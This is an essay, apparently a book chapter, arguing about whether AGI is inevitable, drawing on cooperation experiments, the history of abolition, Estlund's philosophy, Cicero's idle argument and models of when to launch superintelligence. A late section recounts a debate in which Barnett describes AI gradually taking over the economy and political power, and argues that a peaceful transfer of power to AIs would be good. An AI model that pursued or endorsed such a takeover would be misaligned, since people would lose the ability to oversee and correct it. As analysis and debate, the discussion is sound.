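Forecasters assume that people will stay self-interested when they expect employers to replace workers as soon as machines cost less. Others expect people to go on competing amid abundance because they will still seek status, and no amount of output can put everybody in the top tenth. Failure to coordinate results from several motives, but forecasters treat it as a trait when they dismiss a treaty on the grounds that somebody always cheats. A more comforting prediction is that people will still have paid work after full automation because parents will want a human childminder. This assumes that the preference for human company will last, but today's parents grew up without capable machines, and their grandchildren may care less whether a childminder is human.

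The traits that favour racing affect a forecast mainly by making restraint less likely. Suppose, as before, that AGI by some date is 90% likely without restraint and 30% likely with it. A forecaster who thinks human nature rules out restraint will put the chance of AGI at 90%, and one who thinks good institutions make restraint 50% likely will put it at 60%, even if they agree on every technical question.

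The assumption is safest over short periods. A forecast for 2028 depends on people staying as competitive as they are now for two more years, which they surely will. The claim that AGI will come eventually, whatever anyone decides, depends on people staying that competitive until it arrives, however long that takes.

### The case for stability

People inherit a good deal of their character. In 2015 Tinca Polderman and colleagues pooled fifty years of twin studies and found that genetic differences accounted for about half of the variation in the average trait. The human gene pool hardly changes in fifty years, so whatever tendency to rivalry or vanity people inherit will still be there in 2076 unless gene editing removes it.

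But heritability is a ratio,

h² = variance due to genetic differences / total variance,

and it describes differences among people living in a particular range of conditions. It gives no indication of how far a change in conditions could move everyone. Height is about 80% heritable, yet Dutch men are now some 20 centimetres taller than Dutch men were in the mid-nineteenth century.

Anthropologists have also found regularities across cultures. Donald Brown's *Human Universals* (1991) lists features that ethnographers had found in every society they had studied, including status differences, favouritism towards kin, and conflict.

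One famous forecast also went wrong by expecting people to become less acquisitive. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that within a century living standards in rich countries would be four to eight times higher, that people would work about fifteen hours a week, and that they would stop admiring the love of money. He was about right on living standards, but most full-time workers still work more than twice that many hours. Keynes had conceded that the desire to feel superior to others might be insatiable.

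Rivalry between states has the longest record. Thucydides had Athenian envoys explain their empire by fear, honour and interest, and the explanation still sounds current after 2,400 years. But human nature may not be the cause. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1959 that states compete because no higher authority protects them, so even a peaceful government has to arm in case its neighbour is hostile. If Waltz is right, rivalry could continue even if human character improved considerably, but it could also end if some arrangement made each side safer.

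### Bargaining in fifteen small-scale societies

Most experiments on selfishness used university students, who are so alike that researchers couldn't tell human nature from student habits. *In Search of Homo Economicus* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001) reported on a project that sent twelve field researchers to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers.

Their main experiment was the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, receives a sum of money and offers part of it to another, the responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money that way, and if the responder refuses, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, and each knew this about the other, the proposer would offer the smallest possible amount and the responder would accept it. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective*, the fuller account, reports 564 pairs. Each pair played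 once, without learning who their partners were, and the sum to be divided was at least a day's local wages.

In industrial societies the average offer is usually close to 44%. Across these groups it ranged from 26% to 58%.

| Group | Average offer | Offers rejected | Related habit in daily life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga, Peru | 26% | 5% | Families are almost self-sufficient |
| Hadza, Tanzania (small camps) | 27% | 28% | Many hunters share meat only for fear of gossip and ostracism |
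| Tsimané, Bolivia | 37% | 0% | Families rarely work with other families |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | 43% | 27% | Accepting a large gift creates an open-ended debt |
| Aché, Paraguay | 51% | 0% | Hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for everyone to share |
| Lamalera, Indonesia | 58% | 0% | Crews of a dozen or more hunt whales together |

No group behaved as pure self-interest predicts. Hadza proposers came closest, offering about as little as they could without losing money to rejections, but Hadza responders often turned money down. The Au rejected both low offers and offers above half, probably because a large unsolicited gift made them anxious about what they would owe.

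Henrich and colleagues ranked the groups by how much they gained from working together and how much they relied on markets. Generosity rose with both, and the two rankings together explained 68% of the variation in groups' average offers. That is far more than the around 14% that two meaningless rankings would explain by chance with only about fifteen groups. An individual's age, sex and relative wealth explained almost nothing. The result is still a correlation, and people who already share easily with strangers may find it easier to take up trade.

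A low offer may not indicate selfishness. A member of the team suggested in Evonomics that people who keep the money are favouring their family and local network over a stranger. Offers varied between groups, but no group's average was near zero, and Henrich and colleagues take the overall pattern as evidence of limits on how much human sociality can vary.

The results are strong evidence against treating self-interest as a constant. They are weaker evidence against Vinge's premise, which is about rivalry between groups, because sharing the catch fairly within a whaling crew may help it compete with other crews.

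### The same motives under different rules

A disposition can stay the same while the behaviour it produces changes. Sweden spent much of the seventeenth century at war and has not fought a war of its own since 1814. Swedes' genes can't have changed much in between. What changed was that Sweden stopped being a great power, and war stopped being a good way for its rulers to get what they wanted. (Other states took over the rivalry, so the example is more encouraging about Swedes than about Europe.)

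Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), in *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?*, produced a similar change in an experiment. Students played a prisoner's dilemma for real money. If both cooperated, they got $2 each, and if both defected, they got $1 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got $3 and left the other with nothing, so a player always earned a dollar more by defecting. When players could not discuss their strategies, economics majors defected 71.8% of the time and other students 47.3%. In another version, players could promise each other that they would cooperate, though nobody could enforce the promise or find out who had broken it. The rates fell to 28.6% and 25.9%.

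Someone who saw only the first version would have concluded that economics majors' behavior couldn't be changed. Governments are harder to reassure than students who have just met face to face, and they have much more at stake. But they can also do things the students couldn't, such as inspect each other's facilities.

Some invented payoffs show what inspections could change. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 10, racing while its rival holds back at 8, a race between both at 4, and holding back while its rival races at 0. If it thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, it does better to hold back when

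10p > 8p + 4(1 − p),

that is, when p is above two-thirds. Inspections that raised p from 50% to 80% would turn this government from racing to restraint without altering its motives at all. If it valued winning alone at 12, more than joint restraint, no value of p would be enough, and a treaty would need penalties as well. So the important question about human nature, at least for a treaty, is whether leaders would rather win the race or see it called off. Evidence that people are competitive in general doesn't answer it.

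### Slavery

People have cited human nature before to explain why an institution was permanent, as they did with slavery. Aristotle held that some people were slaves by nature. Senator James Henry Hammond of South Carolina argued in 1858 that every society needs a class to do its menial work. After Virginia's legislature debated emancipation in 1831–32, the professor Thomas Dew called every plan for it impracticable. The claims that slavery was natural and that it couldn't be ended reinforced each other, since people tend to idealize what seems unchangeable, and few study how to abolish what they think is natural.

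Some of slavery's critics also thought it permanent. Adam Smith, who considered it cruel and inefficient, told his students in Glasgow in the 1760s that the love of dominating others would probably make it perpetual. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807 and passed a law in 1833 to free most enslaved people in Britain's colonies. Brazil, the last country in the Americas to abolish slavery, did so in 1888.

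Smith may have been right that the love of domination lasts. The International Labour Organization estimated that about 28 million people were still in forced labour in 2021. But he was wrong to infer that this motive would preserve legal slavery, because laws, public opinion and eventually the Royal Navy could all change how people were able to act on it.

Historians disagree about whether abolition had to happen. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery as its Caribbean plantations lost their economic importance. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that the plantations were thriving when Parliament banned the slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain about 1.8% of its national income a year for sixty years, while Cuba and Brazil went on selling sugar grown by slaves.

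If self-interest didn't bring about abolition, luck may have played a larger part. Christopher Leslie Brown argued in *Moral Capital* (2006) that many Britons had disliked slavery for decades without organizing against it, and that opposing it became a way to show national virtue only with the crisis of the American Revolution. The philosopher William MacAskill drew on Brown's work to argue that slavery could have lasted into the industrial age. But Vermont and Pennsylvania moved against slavery in 1777 and 1780, and enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, now Haiti, began freeing themselves in 1791. Several challenges to slavery within fifteen years suggest a common cause, as multiple discoveries do, though these weren't independent, because the abolitionists read and wrote to each other.

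Brown's case seems strong on when and where the first mass movement against slavery arose, but weaker on whether one would ever have arisen. Even if abolition was a fluke, Smith should have called it unlikely rather than calling slavery probably perpetual. Abolition is also a favorable example for the view that human nature can change. Most of the world's governments signed a pact renouncing war in 1928, but eleven years later they were fighting the largest war in history.

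### Believing that people cannot change

Smith's pessimism didn't stop him from condemning slavery. Psychologists have tried changing such beliefs to find out whether they generally affect what people are willing to do. *Promoting the Middle East peace process by changing beliefs about group malleability* (Halperin, Russell and colleagues, 2011) began with a survey of 500 Israeli Jews. Those who believed that groups can change had more positive attitudes towards Palestinians, and those with more positive attitudes were more willing to compromise.

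The team then ran experiments with 76 Israeli Jews, 59 Palestinian citizens of Israel and 53 Palestinians in the West Bank. Dweck, a co-author of the study, describes the method in *Mindsets and Human Nature*. Each participant read one of two articles about aggressive groups, identical except for key phrases that presented groups either as able to change, for example under new leaders, or as unlikely to. Neither article mentioned the other side in the conflict. Participants then answered what they thought was a separate survey. Those who had read that groups can change viewed the other side more favourably and were more willing to make major compromises. In the West Bank, they were also about 70% more likely to agree to meet an Israeli Jew.

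These effects are large for a short article, and the samples were small, with only about 26 people per article in the West Bank. There was also no neutral article, so nobody can tell whether one version made people more conciliatory or the other made them less so. Simao and Brauer (2015) thought the effect might work through fear, because a hostile group that can't change is a permanent threat.

In the best follow-up, *Testing the impact and durability of a group malleability intervention* (2018), an overlapping team of Goldenberg, Cohen-Chen and colleagues gave 508 Israelis one of three five-hour workshops. The workshop on groups' capacity to change improved attitudes, hope and willingness to make concessions more than the one on coping with stress, and it kept this advantage through six months of frequent violence. It did at least as well as the third, on taking the other side's perspective.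 Stanford News (2016) describes an experiment on behaviour in which 141 Jewish and Palestinian-Israeli teenagers built towers of spaghetti and marshmallows in mixed teams. Teams whose members had learned that people can change built towers 59% taller. With four to six students per team, though, the experiment compared only about thirty towers.

Related experiments have gone worse:

- *Conflicts.* Cohen-Chen, Halperin and colleagues (2014), in *Hope in the Middle East*, found that Israeli Jews who thought conflicts in general can change were more hopeful about their own. But in *Examining the impact of learning about a resolved conflict on attitudes*, teaching people about a conflict that had ended strengthened the belief that conflicts can change without significantly raising hope for peace.
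- *Prejudice.* Bailey and Knobe (2023), in *Biological Essentialism Correlates With (But Doesn’t Cause?) Intergroup Bias*, expected that making people see social groups as biologically fixed would increase prejudice. They managed to shift the belief, and prejudice stayed where it was.
- *School results.* Dweck is best known for the theory that students do better if they believe ability can grow. Macnamara (2022) found that in the six best studies of programmes teaching this, with 13,571 students, the average gain in achievement was 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero.
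- *Empathy.* *Failing Motivated Empathy Interventions* covers four preregistered studies with 3,782 participants. Encouraging beliefs about empathy generally failed to increase it, but teaching people that empathy is limited reduced it.

The last result suggests that Halperin's "unlikely to change" article may account for most of the difference between the groups in that study. If so, telling people that rivalry is permanent could do harm that telling them the opposite wouldn't undo. This is a guess based on two quite different sets of experiments. Believing an enemy can't change probably makes people less willing to compromise in a long conflict, but it is much less certain that such beliefs matter everywhere. A direct test for AI would have Americans and Chinese read either a neutral article or one of two matched articles saying that rival states can or can't learn to cooperate, then ask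 them about a joint limit on training runs.

### Whether economics students learn to be selfish

Economics courses expose students to a model of human nature in which everyone is self-interested, and they do so for longer than a typical experiment. Frank and colleagues found that economics majors defected more often than other students, which could mean that learning the model makes students more selfish, or that selfish people choose economics.

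Some evidence suggests that studying economics makes students less cooperative. In games without promises, other students defected less in their last two years of college than in their first two (40.2% against 53.7%), while the rate for economics majors barely fell (70.0% against 73.7%). The researchers also asked students at the start and end of a term whether they would return a lost envelope containing $100 or report a billing error. Answers became more cynical in an economics course whose lecturer stressed the prisoner's dilemma than in another economics course, and more cynical in both than in an astronomy course.

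Yezer, Goldfarb and Poppen (1996), in *Does Studying Economics Discourage Cooperation?*, replied that behaviour in such games is a poor guide to how people behave in real life, where economics students may be more cooperative. Frey and Meier (2003) noted that only two earlier studies had looked outside the laboratory, and that the findings were much less uniform than Frank and colleagues had suggested.

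Comparing first-year students with final-year students can mislead, because they are different people. Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish?*, tested the same students before and after a course and compared the changes with those in a control group. Girardi (2024), in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?*, writes that 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst played games for real money at the start and end of a semester. They came from four microeconomics courses and one nutrition course. The economics students were slightly less generous at the start, and the course had no discernible effect on their selfishness or on how selfish they expected others to be.

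That result looked less decisive after Sundemo and Löfgren (2025), in *Do business and economics studies erode prosocial values?*, followed more than 900 students in a business and economics degree and found that they became less prosocial than comparable students. The youngest changed most. The results may differ because one semester is too short to show the change, or because stated values shift more easily than behaviour with money at stake. Selection clearly explains part of the original gap. Training may add something over several years, but it doesn't turn cooperative people into the self-interested people described in textbooks.

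Expectations about the other player made a larger difference. When Frank and colleagues asked students what they would do if they knew their partner would defect, 30 of 31 economics students and 36 of 41 others said they would defect too. People who aren't selfish can still race if they are sure the other side will.

### "Will not" and "cannot"

Even if a forecaster is right that governments will never agree to limit AI, it may still be true that they ought to. The philosopher David Estlund, who developed this point in *Utopophobia* (2020), accepts that nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, but he denies that a demand is impossible to meet because people are reliably too selfish to meet it.

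His test of ability is whether a person would tend to succeed if they tried and didn't give up. A professor who will certainly never dance like a chicken in front of a class is still able to. Someone who dumps rubbish by the roadside, and can't summon the will to do otherwise, is able to stop in the same sense, so the lack of will is no excuse, even if everybody shares it. In terms of probabilities, "cannot" is a claim about P(success | sustained effort), which can be high even when P(sustained effort), the subject of "will not", is close to zero.

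Estlund's test helps clarify the phrase "open to A" in the definition of an unavoidable technology. Under this test, a joint limit on AI is open to the main states if they would probably achieve it by trying, however unlikely they are to try.

Critics reply that people are sometimes unable even to try. A person with severe agoraphobia could walk outside if they tried, but we don't usually blame them for staying in. David Wiens has argued that limits on motivation can restrict what justice demands, and if competitiveness constrained people as a phobia does, Estlund's distinction would be much less convincing. Competitiveness doesn't seem to constrain people that much, since students' behaviour changed a lot when they were free to exchange promises.

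Groups are a harder problem, as an example from Estlund shows. A patient will die without an operation that needs one doctor to cut and another to stitch. Each doctor intends to go golfing whatever the other does. Cutting without stitching would only make the death more painful, so neither doctor ought to operate alone, yet the patient dies when the two could have prevented it. Estlund answers that the pair fall under a requirement that neither doctor violates individually. Many philosophers find that strange, because nobody can be blamed for breaking it. A government that would gladly stop if its rival did is in much the same position as one of the doctors.

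Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter imagined a Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but will never finish the review if he accepts. They concluded that he should decline, although the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. Estlund can agree, since his claim is about what justice requires and leaves room for different advice to people who won't comply. A legislator can therefore believe that the main states ought to stop, predict that they won't, and work on safety rules in the meantime, but the prediction doesn't justify giving up the belief that they ought to stop.

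### Forecasts that change the motives they rely on

Some forecasters hold human motives fixed while predicting technology that could alter them. Vinge argued that natural competitiveness makes superhuman intelligence inevitable, then predicted that afterwards "mind and self will be vastly more labile than in the past". Barnett and colleagues think "unavoidable economic incentives" have already determined the course of civilization, but they also expect people might learn to "sculpt our emotional states with precision". Incentives depend on what people want, and people who can edit their emotions can presumably change some of their wants too.

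A forecast can consistently assume that human motives stay fixed until AGI arrives and change only afterwards. Vinge's forecast of AGI's arrival requires only that they stay fixed until then. The assumption becomes a problem when a forecaster extends it past that point, for example to argue that competition will still be driving everything a century later. Motives might also change before AGI arrives. Drugs such as semaglutide already weaken hunger, which is at least as old a motive as rivalry, and something similar for aggression or ambition might be possible without AGI.

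People who could change their motives wouldn't necessarily make themselves gentler. Ambitious people might choose to become more ambitious, and a state that made its citizens less competitive could lose to one that didn't. Vinge thought a machine mind built from scratch might be more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon", but he also expected competition to favour machines without strict safety rules, because the rules would make them less capable. A forecaster who expects people to remain competitive even once they can change their motives therefore has to argue that those who stayed competitive would win, and that the others couldn't agree to stop them.

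## What follows for values if a technology cannot be avoided

Suppose a forecaster wins every argument so far. People stay competitive, no treaty holds, and AGI is unavoidable even for all states acting together. Many people would conclude that we should accept it. Written out, with T for the technology, the reasoning usually goes like this:

1. T will happen whatever anyone does.
2. Nobody has a duty to do what they can't do.
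3. So nobody has a duty to prevent T.
4. So we should accept T.
5. So T is good, or we should bring it about sooner, or there is nothing left to decide about it.

The argument works as far as line 3. If no action open to a government would stop T, the government does no wrong by failing to stop it. But line 1 must be true in a strong sense. Given Estlund's distinction between "will not" and "cannot", a prediction that governments won't try to stop T isn't enough. Evidence that no single government could stop T alone isn't enough either.

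It also matters how close to certain T is. An agent who can lower the chance of T only from 100% to 97% has no duty to prevent it. But if T would kill a million people, that reduction would save 30,000 lives on average, and the agent may well have a duty to attempt it.

Line 4 is ambiguous, because accepting T can mean giving up on preventing it or approving of it. Giving up is reasonable if trying to prevent T has drawbacks and can't succeed, but T's being inevitable isn't a reason to approve of it. Japan will have more large earthquakes whatever its government does, but that doesn't make earthquakes good or mean that the next one should come sooner. The government also still has decisions to make, since Japan's building codes strongly affect how many people an earthquake kills.

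The same point can be put as a formula. Let d be a version of T, with a particular date, design, set of safeguards and owner, and let V(d) be how good that version is. The expected value of an action a is then

Σ P(d | a) × V(d),

summed over all the versions. The formula has no term for a world without T, because that world has probability zero under every action. How T compares with its absence therefore stops mattering to the decision, and only the comparison between versions is left. An AGI that one company controls in 2030 and an AGI that several governments supervise in 2045 both count as T. People need their values as much as before to choose between them.

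### The idle argument

Cicero's *On Fate*, in the translation on the Logic Museum website, presents an ancient argument that draws an even stronger conclusion from inevitability. If you are fated to recover from an illness, you will recover whether or not you call a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't, even with a doctor. One or the other is fated, so there is no point in calling a doctor. Philosophers named this the idle argument because anyone who followed it would never do anything. Cicero adds that the argument can be made without the word "fate", from the claim that "you will recover" has always been true or always been false. Presumably it could also be made from a perfectly reliable forecast.

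The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus believed that everything happens by fate, but he rejected the idle argument, which says that it is therefore pointless to act. He thought that some outcomes, such as the death of Socrates, come on their appointed day whatever anyone does. Other outcomes are fated only together with the actions that bring them about. Laius, for example, can't be fated to have a son whether or not he sleeps with a woman. In the same way, a patient may be fated to recover by calling a doctor, in which case the call is fated too.

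The error in the idle argument is to treat a high P(T) as if it implied a high P(T | a) for every action a. Suppose 95% of patients call a doctor, 98% of those patients recover, and only 30% of the others do. About 95% of all patients then recover. A patient who knows only this overall rate can be confident of recovering, but would be wrong to infer that the doctor is unnecessary.

AGI resembles Milo's wrestling match because it can't arrive unless people design it, pay for it and build the data centres. So "AGI will happen" has to mean that enough people will keep choosing to do these things. Such choices are easy to overlook. According to Plato, Socrates refused his friend Crito's offer to get him out of prison, so even the day of Socrates's death, which Chrysippus used as an example of a day fixed in advance, depended partly on what Socrates decided.

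Carneades, a sceptic, also thought the idle argument was carelessly put together, and he argued against fate differently. If earlier causes settle everything, he reasoned, nothing is in our power. But something is in our power, so not everything happens by fate. Philosophers still argue about this, but people who call AGI inevitable rarely mean that earlier causes settle everything. And a decision can be worth making well even if earlier causes determine how it turns out.

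Drago turns the idle argument against people who promote what they call inevitable. If they truly believed it was inevitable, they wouldn't need to do anything. Yet Marx wrote a pamphlet to instigate the revolution he had predicted, Calvin preached to people whose salvation he believed God had already decided, and Mechanize is hiring. The objection is amusing but weak, because Chrysippus's reply answers it too. Marx could have thought that the revolution was bound to come partly because people would write pamphlets. Defending Mechanize this way, however, means admitting that engineers' choices are among the causes of automation, which is hard to reconcile with the picture in Mechanize's essay of humanity as a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever people try.

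### Whether to hurry

The Mechanize essay ends by arguing that full automation is desirable, and it bases this claim on a list of benefits, not on automation being inevitable. Barnett and colleagues expect vast material abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend the lives of billions of people alive today, and they think it might become possible to eliminate chronic pain. They conclude that people should accelerate automation rather than delay it, because the benefits will probably far exceed the drawbacks.

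Barnett and colleagues have a case for building the technology only if they are right about its benefits, whether or not it is inevitable. But they compare all the benefits of automation with all its harms, which is a way to choose between having it and not having it, and they have just argued that nobody has that choice. If automation is coming anyway, most of its benefits and harms are coming too. Hurrying would save whatever people would lose by waiting, above all the lives of those who would die before the cures arrived, but people would lose whatever improvements they could have made in the meantime.

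Readers made similar points in a 2025 discussion that the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit started in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*. One noted that the relevant downsides are those of developing the technology earlier, when people know less about how to do it properly. Another observed that even if a car going at 60 mph will inevitably stop, its passengers will care whether it stops by braking or by hitting a wall.

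Suppose AGI is certain to arrive, either now or in ten years. The chance of a good outcome is 60% if it arrives now and 70% if it arrives later, because researchers will have had time to make it safer. Let G be the value of a good outcome, B the value of a bad one and C the total cost of the delay. Arrival now is worth 0.6G + 0.4B, and arrival later is worth 0.7G + 0.3B − C. Waiting is therefore better if

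0.1 × (G − B) > C.

This condition doesn't include whether AGI is certain to arrive, so someone who thinks it is inevitable and someone who thinks it is avoidable should compare the two dates in the same way. Their answer should depend on what would be lost by the delay.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares life expectancy with and without superintelligence, counting only the interests of people who already exist. Without it, they have about 40 years left on average. With it, they would have about 1,400, since medicine could hold everyone's risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old. He assumes that a failed launch would kill everyone immediately. In his simplest model, launching superintelligence raises life expectancy as long as the chance of failure is below about 97%, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is roughly 40. But that model compares launching now with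 never launching, so it doesn't help someone who thinks superintelligence can't be avoided.

We can apply Bostrom's figures to the 60% and 70% case instead. His timing model assumes that people die at a constant rate until superintelligence arrives, and a life expectancy of 40 years implies a rate of 2.5% a year. He also mentions that 170,000 people die every day, which comes to about 620 million over ten years, or roughly 8% of everyone alive. The table shows the average number of years a person now alive can expect under each assumption.

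| | Launch now | Wait ten years, 2.5% die each year | Wait ten years, 170,000 die each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still alive at launch | 100% | 78% | 92% |
| Years lived while waiting | 0 | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| Chance of a good outcome | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Expected years after launch | 840 | 763 | 902 |
| Total expected years | 840 | 772 | 911 |

Waiting is the better choice if fewer than about 15% of people would die during the wait. Assuming a constant death rate puts the share above that threshold. This assumption makes the mathematics easier, but it greatly exaggerates how many people would die in the next ten years, since most people alive are young or middle-aged. The actual number of deaths is therefore the better guide for this choice, and it is low enough to favour waiting. With a smaller gain in safety or a much longer delay, launching now could easily be better.

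The result also depends on whose interests count. If a bad outcome means extinction, giving weight to future generations makes ten extra points of safety far more valuable. Bostrom, replying in a LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, said he wouldn't endorse his person-affecting stance all things considered, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view. A critic in the same discussion expected people to quote the paper as vague support for acceleration anyway. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the accelerationist position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58, so he has more to gain than most people from an early cure for ageing, but he worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

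People who agree on how long to pause may still disagree about when. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a period of rapid AI progress in which a one-month pause is most valuable at the start. Its value then falls and turns negative after about 16 months, because by then the existing AI model is dangerous to keep using and little danger is left for further safety research to prevent. A pause that moves computing power into safety research is worth more than twice as much at the start, but its value turns negative less than a month after that of an ordinary pause.

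Bostrom, by contrast, often favours moving quickly to AGI and pausing briefly before full deployment. His advice works better if stronger models make safety research much more productive, which, by the other paper's own account, could reverse its result. Nobody has good data yet on whether they do.

### "Someone else will do it"

Barnett and colleagues describe their choice as one between hastening automation and waiting "for others to initiate it in our absence". This is a replaceability argument, the claim that an act makes no difference because someone else would do the same thing.

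In 1973, the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons but is offered a job researching them. If George turns it down, the job will go to a rival who will pursue the work with more enthusiasm. Judged only by the effect on weapons research, the world would be slightly better if George accepted. Williams thought it also mattered that George would be spending his life on a project he believes is wrong.

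How replaceable someone is depends on the labour market. When one worker refuses a kind of work, pay for it rises slightly, which attracts other workers and also leads employers to hire fewer. In the standard supply-and-demand model, the net loss, as a fraction of one worker, is

D / (D + S),

where D measures how strongly employers' demand responds to pay and S how strongly the supply of workers does. If D is 1 and S is 5, a refusal removes only a sixth of a worker, and the replaceability argument is mostly right. If S is 0.2, it removes five-sixths of a worker, and the argument is mostly wrong.

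Drago thinks the supply of leading AI researchers is very limited. He notes that Meta offered one researcher a billion dollars, was refused, and reportedly had to add another $500 million. On this evidence, the argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weakest for the people whose work matters most. It is much stronger for an engineer with common skills at a large company. It may also become stronger for leading researchers as AI does more of the research.

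A replacement with the same skills may behave differently. A careful engineer might have reason to stay at a laboratory because a careless one could take the job. But if a well-known researcher resigns in public, colleagues may follow, so it is no longer enough to consider the effect of replacing one worker. Each member of a group can also be right that the others would go ahead anyway, even though the group as a whole could have stopped.

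The replaceability argument also gives nobody a reason to join Mechanize. If an engineer makes no difference, she can't accelerate automation by working there. Barnett and colleagues can avoid this problem by saying that she can't affect whether automation happens but can affect when. That seems to be their view, and it is consistent. But then she is partly responsible for the date and its consequences, whether those are lives saved by earlier cures or accidents that a slower pace would have prevented.

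In 1976 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued that the myth of inevitability relieves everyone who believes it of responsibility. The Convivial Society's *Manufactured Inevitability and the Need for Courage* quotes him calling the myth "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience" and replying, "But in fact there are actors." He described a university officer who defended an unpopular policy by asking what good a moral stand would have done, and answered that the good of a moral act lies in the act itself.

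His reply about actors is the stronger one. Murderers are guilty even though their victims would have died eventually, so an inevitable outcome doesn't excuse the person who brings it about. Being unable to act otherwise might excuse someone, but an engineer who can resign is able to act otherwise. His claim that moral acts are good in themselves is more disputed. A strict consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, would reject it and side with the university officer if a stand would have achieved nothing. But the consequentialist would still have to estimate what the stand would achieve, and a general belief in inevitability doesn't provide that estimate.

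Some people are also more responsible for a technology than others. The Convivial Society argues that talk of inevitability hides the responsibility of those with the most power over a technology. A student whose university requires AI training has few alternatives, but the officials who set the requirement had many.

### Kulveit and Barnett

Drago and Weizenbaum suspect that people believe in inevitability because the belief is convenient. Kulveit made this charge directly against the Mechanize essay, calling it an example of the justifications that smart people invent when they do harmful things. He guessed that people who stake their careers, money and status on making human labour worthless "will work really hard to not see the choice".

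A reader objected that Mechanize's founders seemed to have held similar views well before they started the company, so the company couldn't explain those views. Kulveit answered with a comment Matthew Barnett had written about two years earlier, which described AI gradually taking over the economy and then political power, until its values drifted and humans were disempowered or extinct. Barnett called this scenario somewhat likely and "very bad", and wasn't sure what to do about it. He put its chance at no more than 50%, mainly because he thought people might use AI to foresee the problem and act against it. Kulveit argued that Barnett had since moved from worry to enthusiasm and had forgotten his own argument against inevitability.

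Barnett replied that his views had changed on various questions, but less than Kulveit inferred. He quoted another of his comments from 2023, which said that a peaceful AI takeover would be good. He still largely agreed with the comment that Kulveit had found, but said he had worded it badly by failing to distinguish violent takeovers from peaceful ones. He thinks it would be wrong for AIs to seize power by force, but probably good, or at least neutral, for people to willingly transfer power to them through law and trade. He supports acceleration because faster medical progress could save billions of lives, and he doubts that a pause would greatly reduce the risk of a violent takeover.

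The 2023 quotation is good evidence that Barnett held an important part of his moral outlook before the company. It doesn't show that he already wanted to speed AI up. Kulveit's better point is that the earlier comment included a way to change the outcome, which the later essay doesn't discuss. But the essay is short and has three authors, so the omission is weak evidence about what Barnett believes.

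The timing of Barnett's comments can't show why he changed his emphasis. A person may adjust their values to suit their company, found a company because of their values, or change their mind after hearing a good argument, and all three could produce the same sequence of comments. The dispute about economics students has the same difficulty, but researchers there could compare hundreds of students with a control group. Experiments can test whether people in general come to like what they expect, but they can't explain one person's change. Even if Kulveit were right about Barnett's motives, that wouldn't refute the case for earlier cures.

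### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's version of the fable, a hungry fox sees ripe grapes that he can't reach and declares them too green. The philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, uses the fable to define adaptive preferences, which people form because the alternatives seem out of reach. Elster asks why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options has already shaped those wants. Keeping the fox from the grapes seems to do him no harm, since he now thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he can't have them.

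Some people may have stopped wanting AI development to slow down because they believed nobody could slow it. Their answers to opinion polls would then be poor evidence about whether slowing down is worthwhile. A government might still treat a poll in which most people say they don't want a slowdown as a reason not to slow development.

Elster accepted some adjustments to circumstances. He contrasted adaptive preferences with character planning, in which a person recognizes a limit and deliberately shapes their wants to fit it. For example, a violinist who loses a finger and takes up conducting is not acting irrationally. Elster noted that character planners usually come to place more value on what they can have, while people with adaptive preferences devalue what they can't have, often more than they need to.

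But he had trouble saying exactly what separates the two. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, shows that unconscious formation alone can't set adaptive preferences apart, because most ordinary wants, such as the desire for food, also form unconsciously. Colburn proposes that a preference is adaptive when its real explanation has to stay hidden from the person who has it. The fox can't think "these grapes are sour, and my only reason for thinking so is that I can't reach them", because noticing the reason would destroy the belief. The violinist can say openly why she took up conducting and still want to do it.

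Colburn's test sorts attitudes to AI fairly well. An engineer who says "I would rather nobody built AGI, but somebody will, so I work on making it safe" is planning around a limit. An engineer who has come to admire AGI only because it seems unstoppable couldn't admit that reason and keep admiring it. In practice, both could apply the test by imagining they had learned that governments could easily prevent AGI. The first would welcome the news. If the second engineer's admiration faded, it was probably adaptive. Barnett would presumably pass, since he can point to medical benefits that don't depend on inevitability. The test's weakness is that people have to apply it to themselves, and a hidden explanation is by definition hard for them to see.

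Inconsistency may be easier for other people to spot. Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning leaves a person with coherent preferences and sour grapes doesn't. The fox who dismisses the grapes he can't reach may still want others just like them. Similarly, someone who insists on years of testing for new medicines and aircraft but sees no value in testing AI for longer should be able to say what makes AI different. "It can't be slowed down" wouldn't be an answer, because it is about whether longer testing is possible, not whether it would be valuable.

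### Planning around what cannot be changed

Forecasters who call AGI inevitable often want people to prepare for it, and there is a good case for doing so, because people who refuse to plan for an outcome they dislike may end up with a worse version of it. A coastal city can build sea walls without endorsing climate change. Al Gore wrote in 1992 that adapting to global warming was a kind of laziness, because he feared it would distract people from preventing it. He later said he had been wrong not to see that both were necessary.

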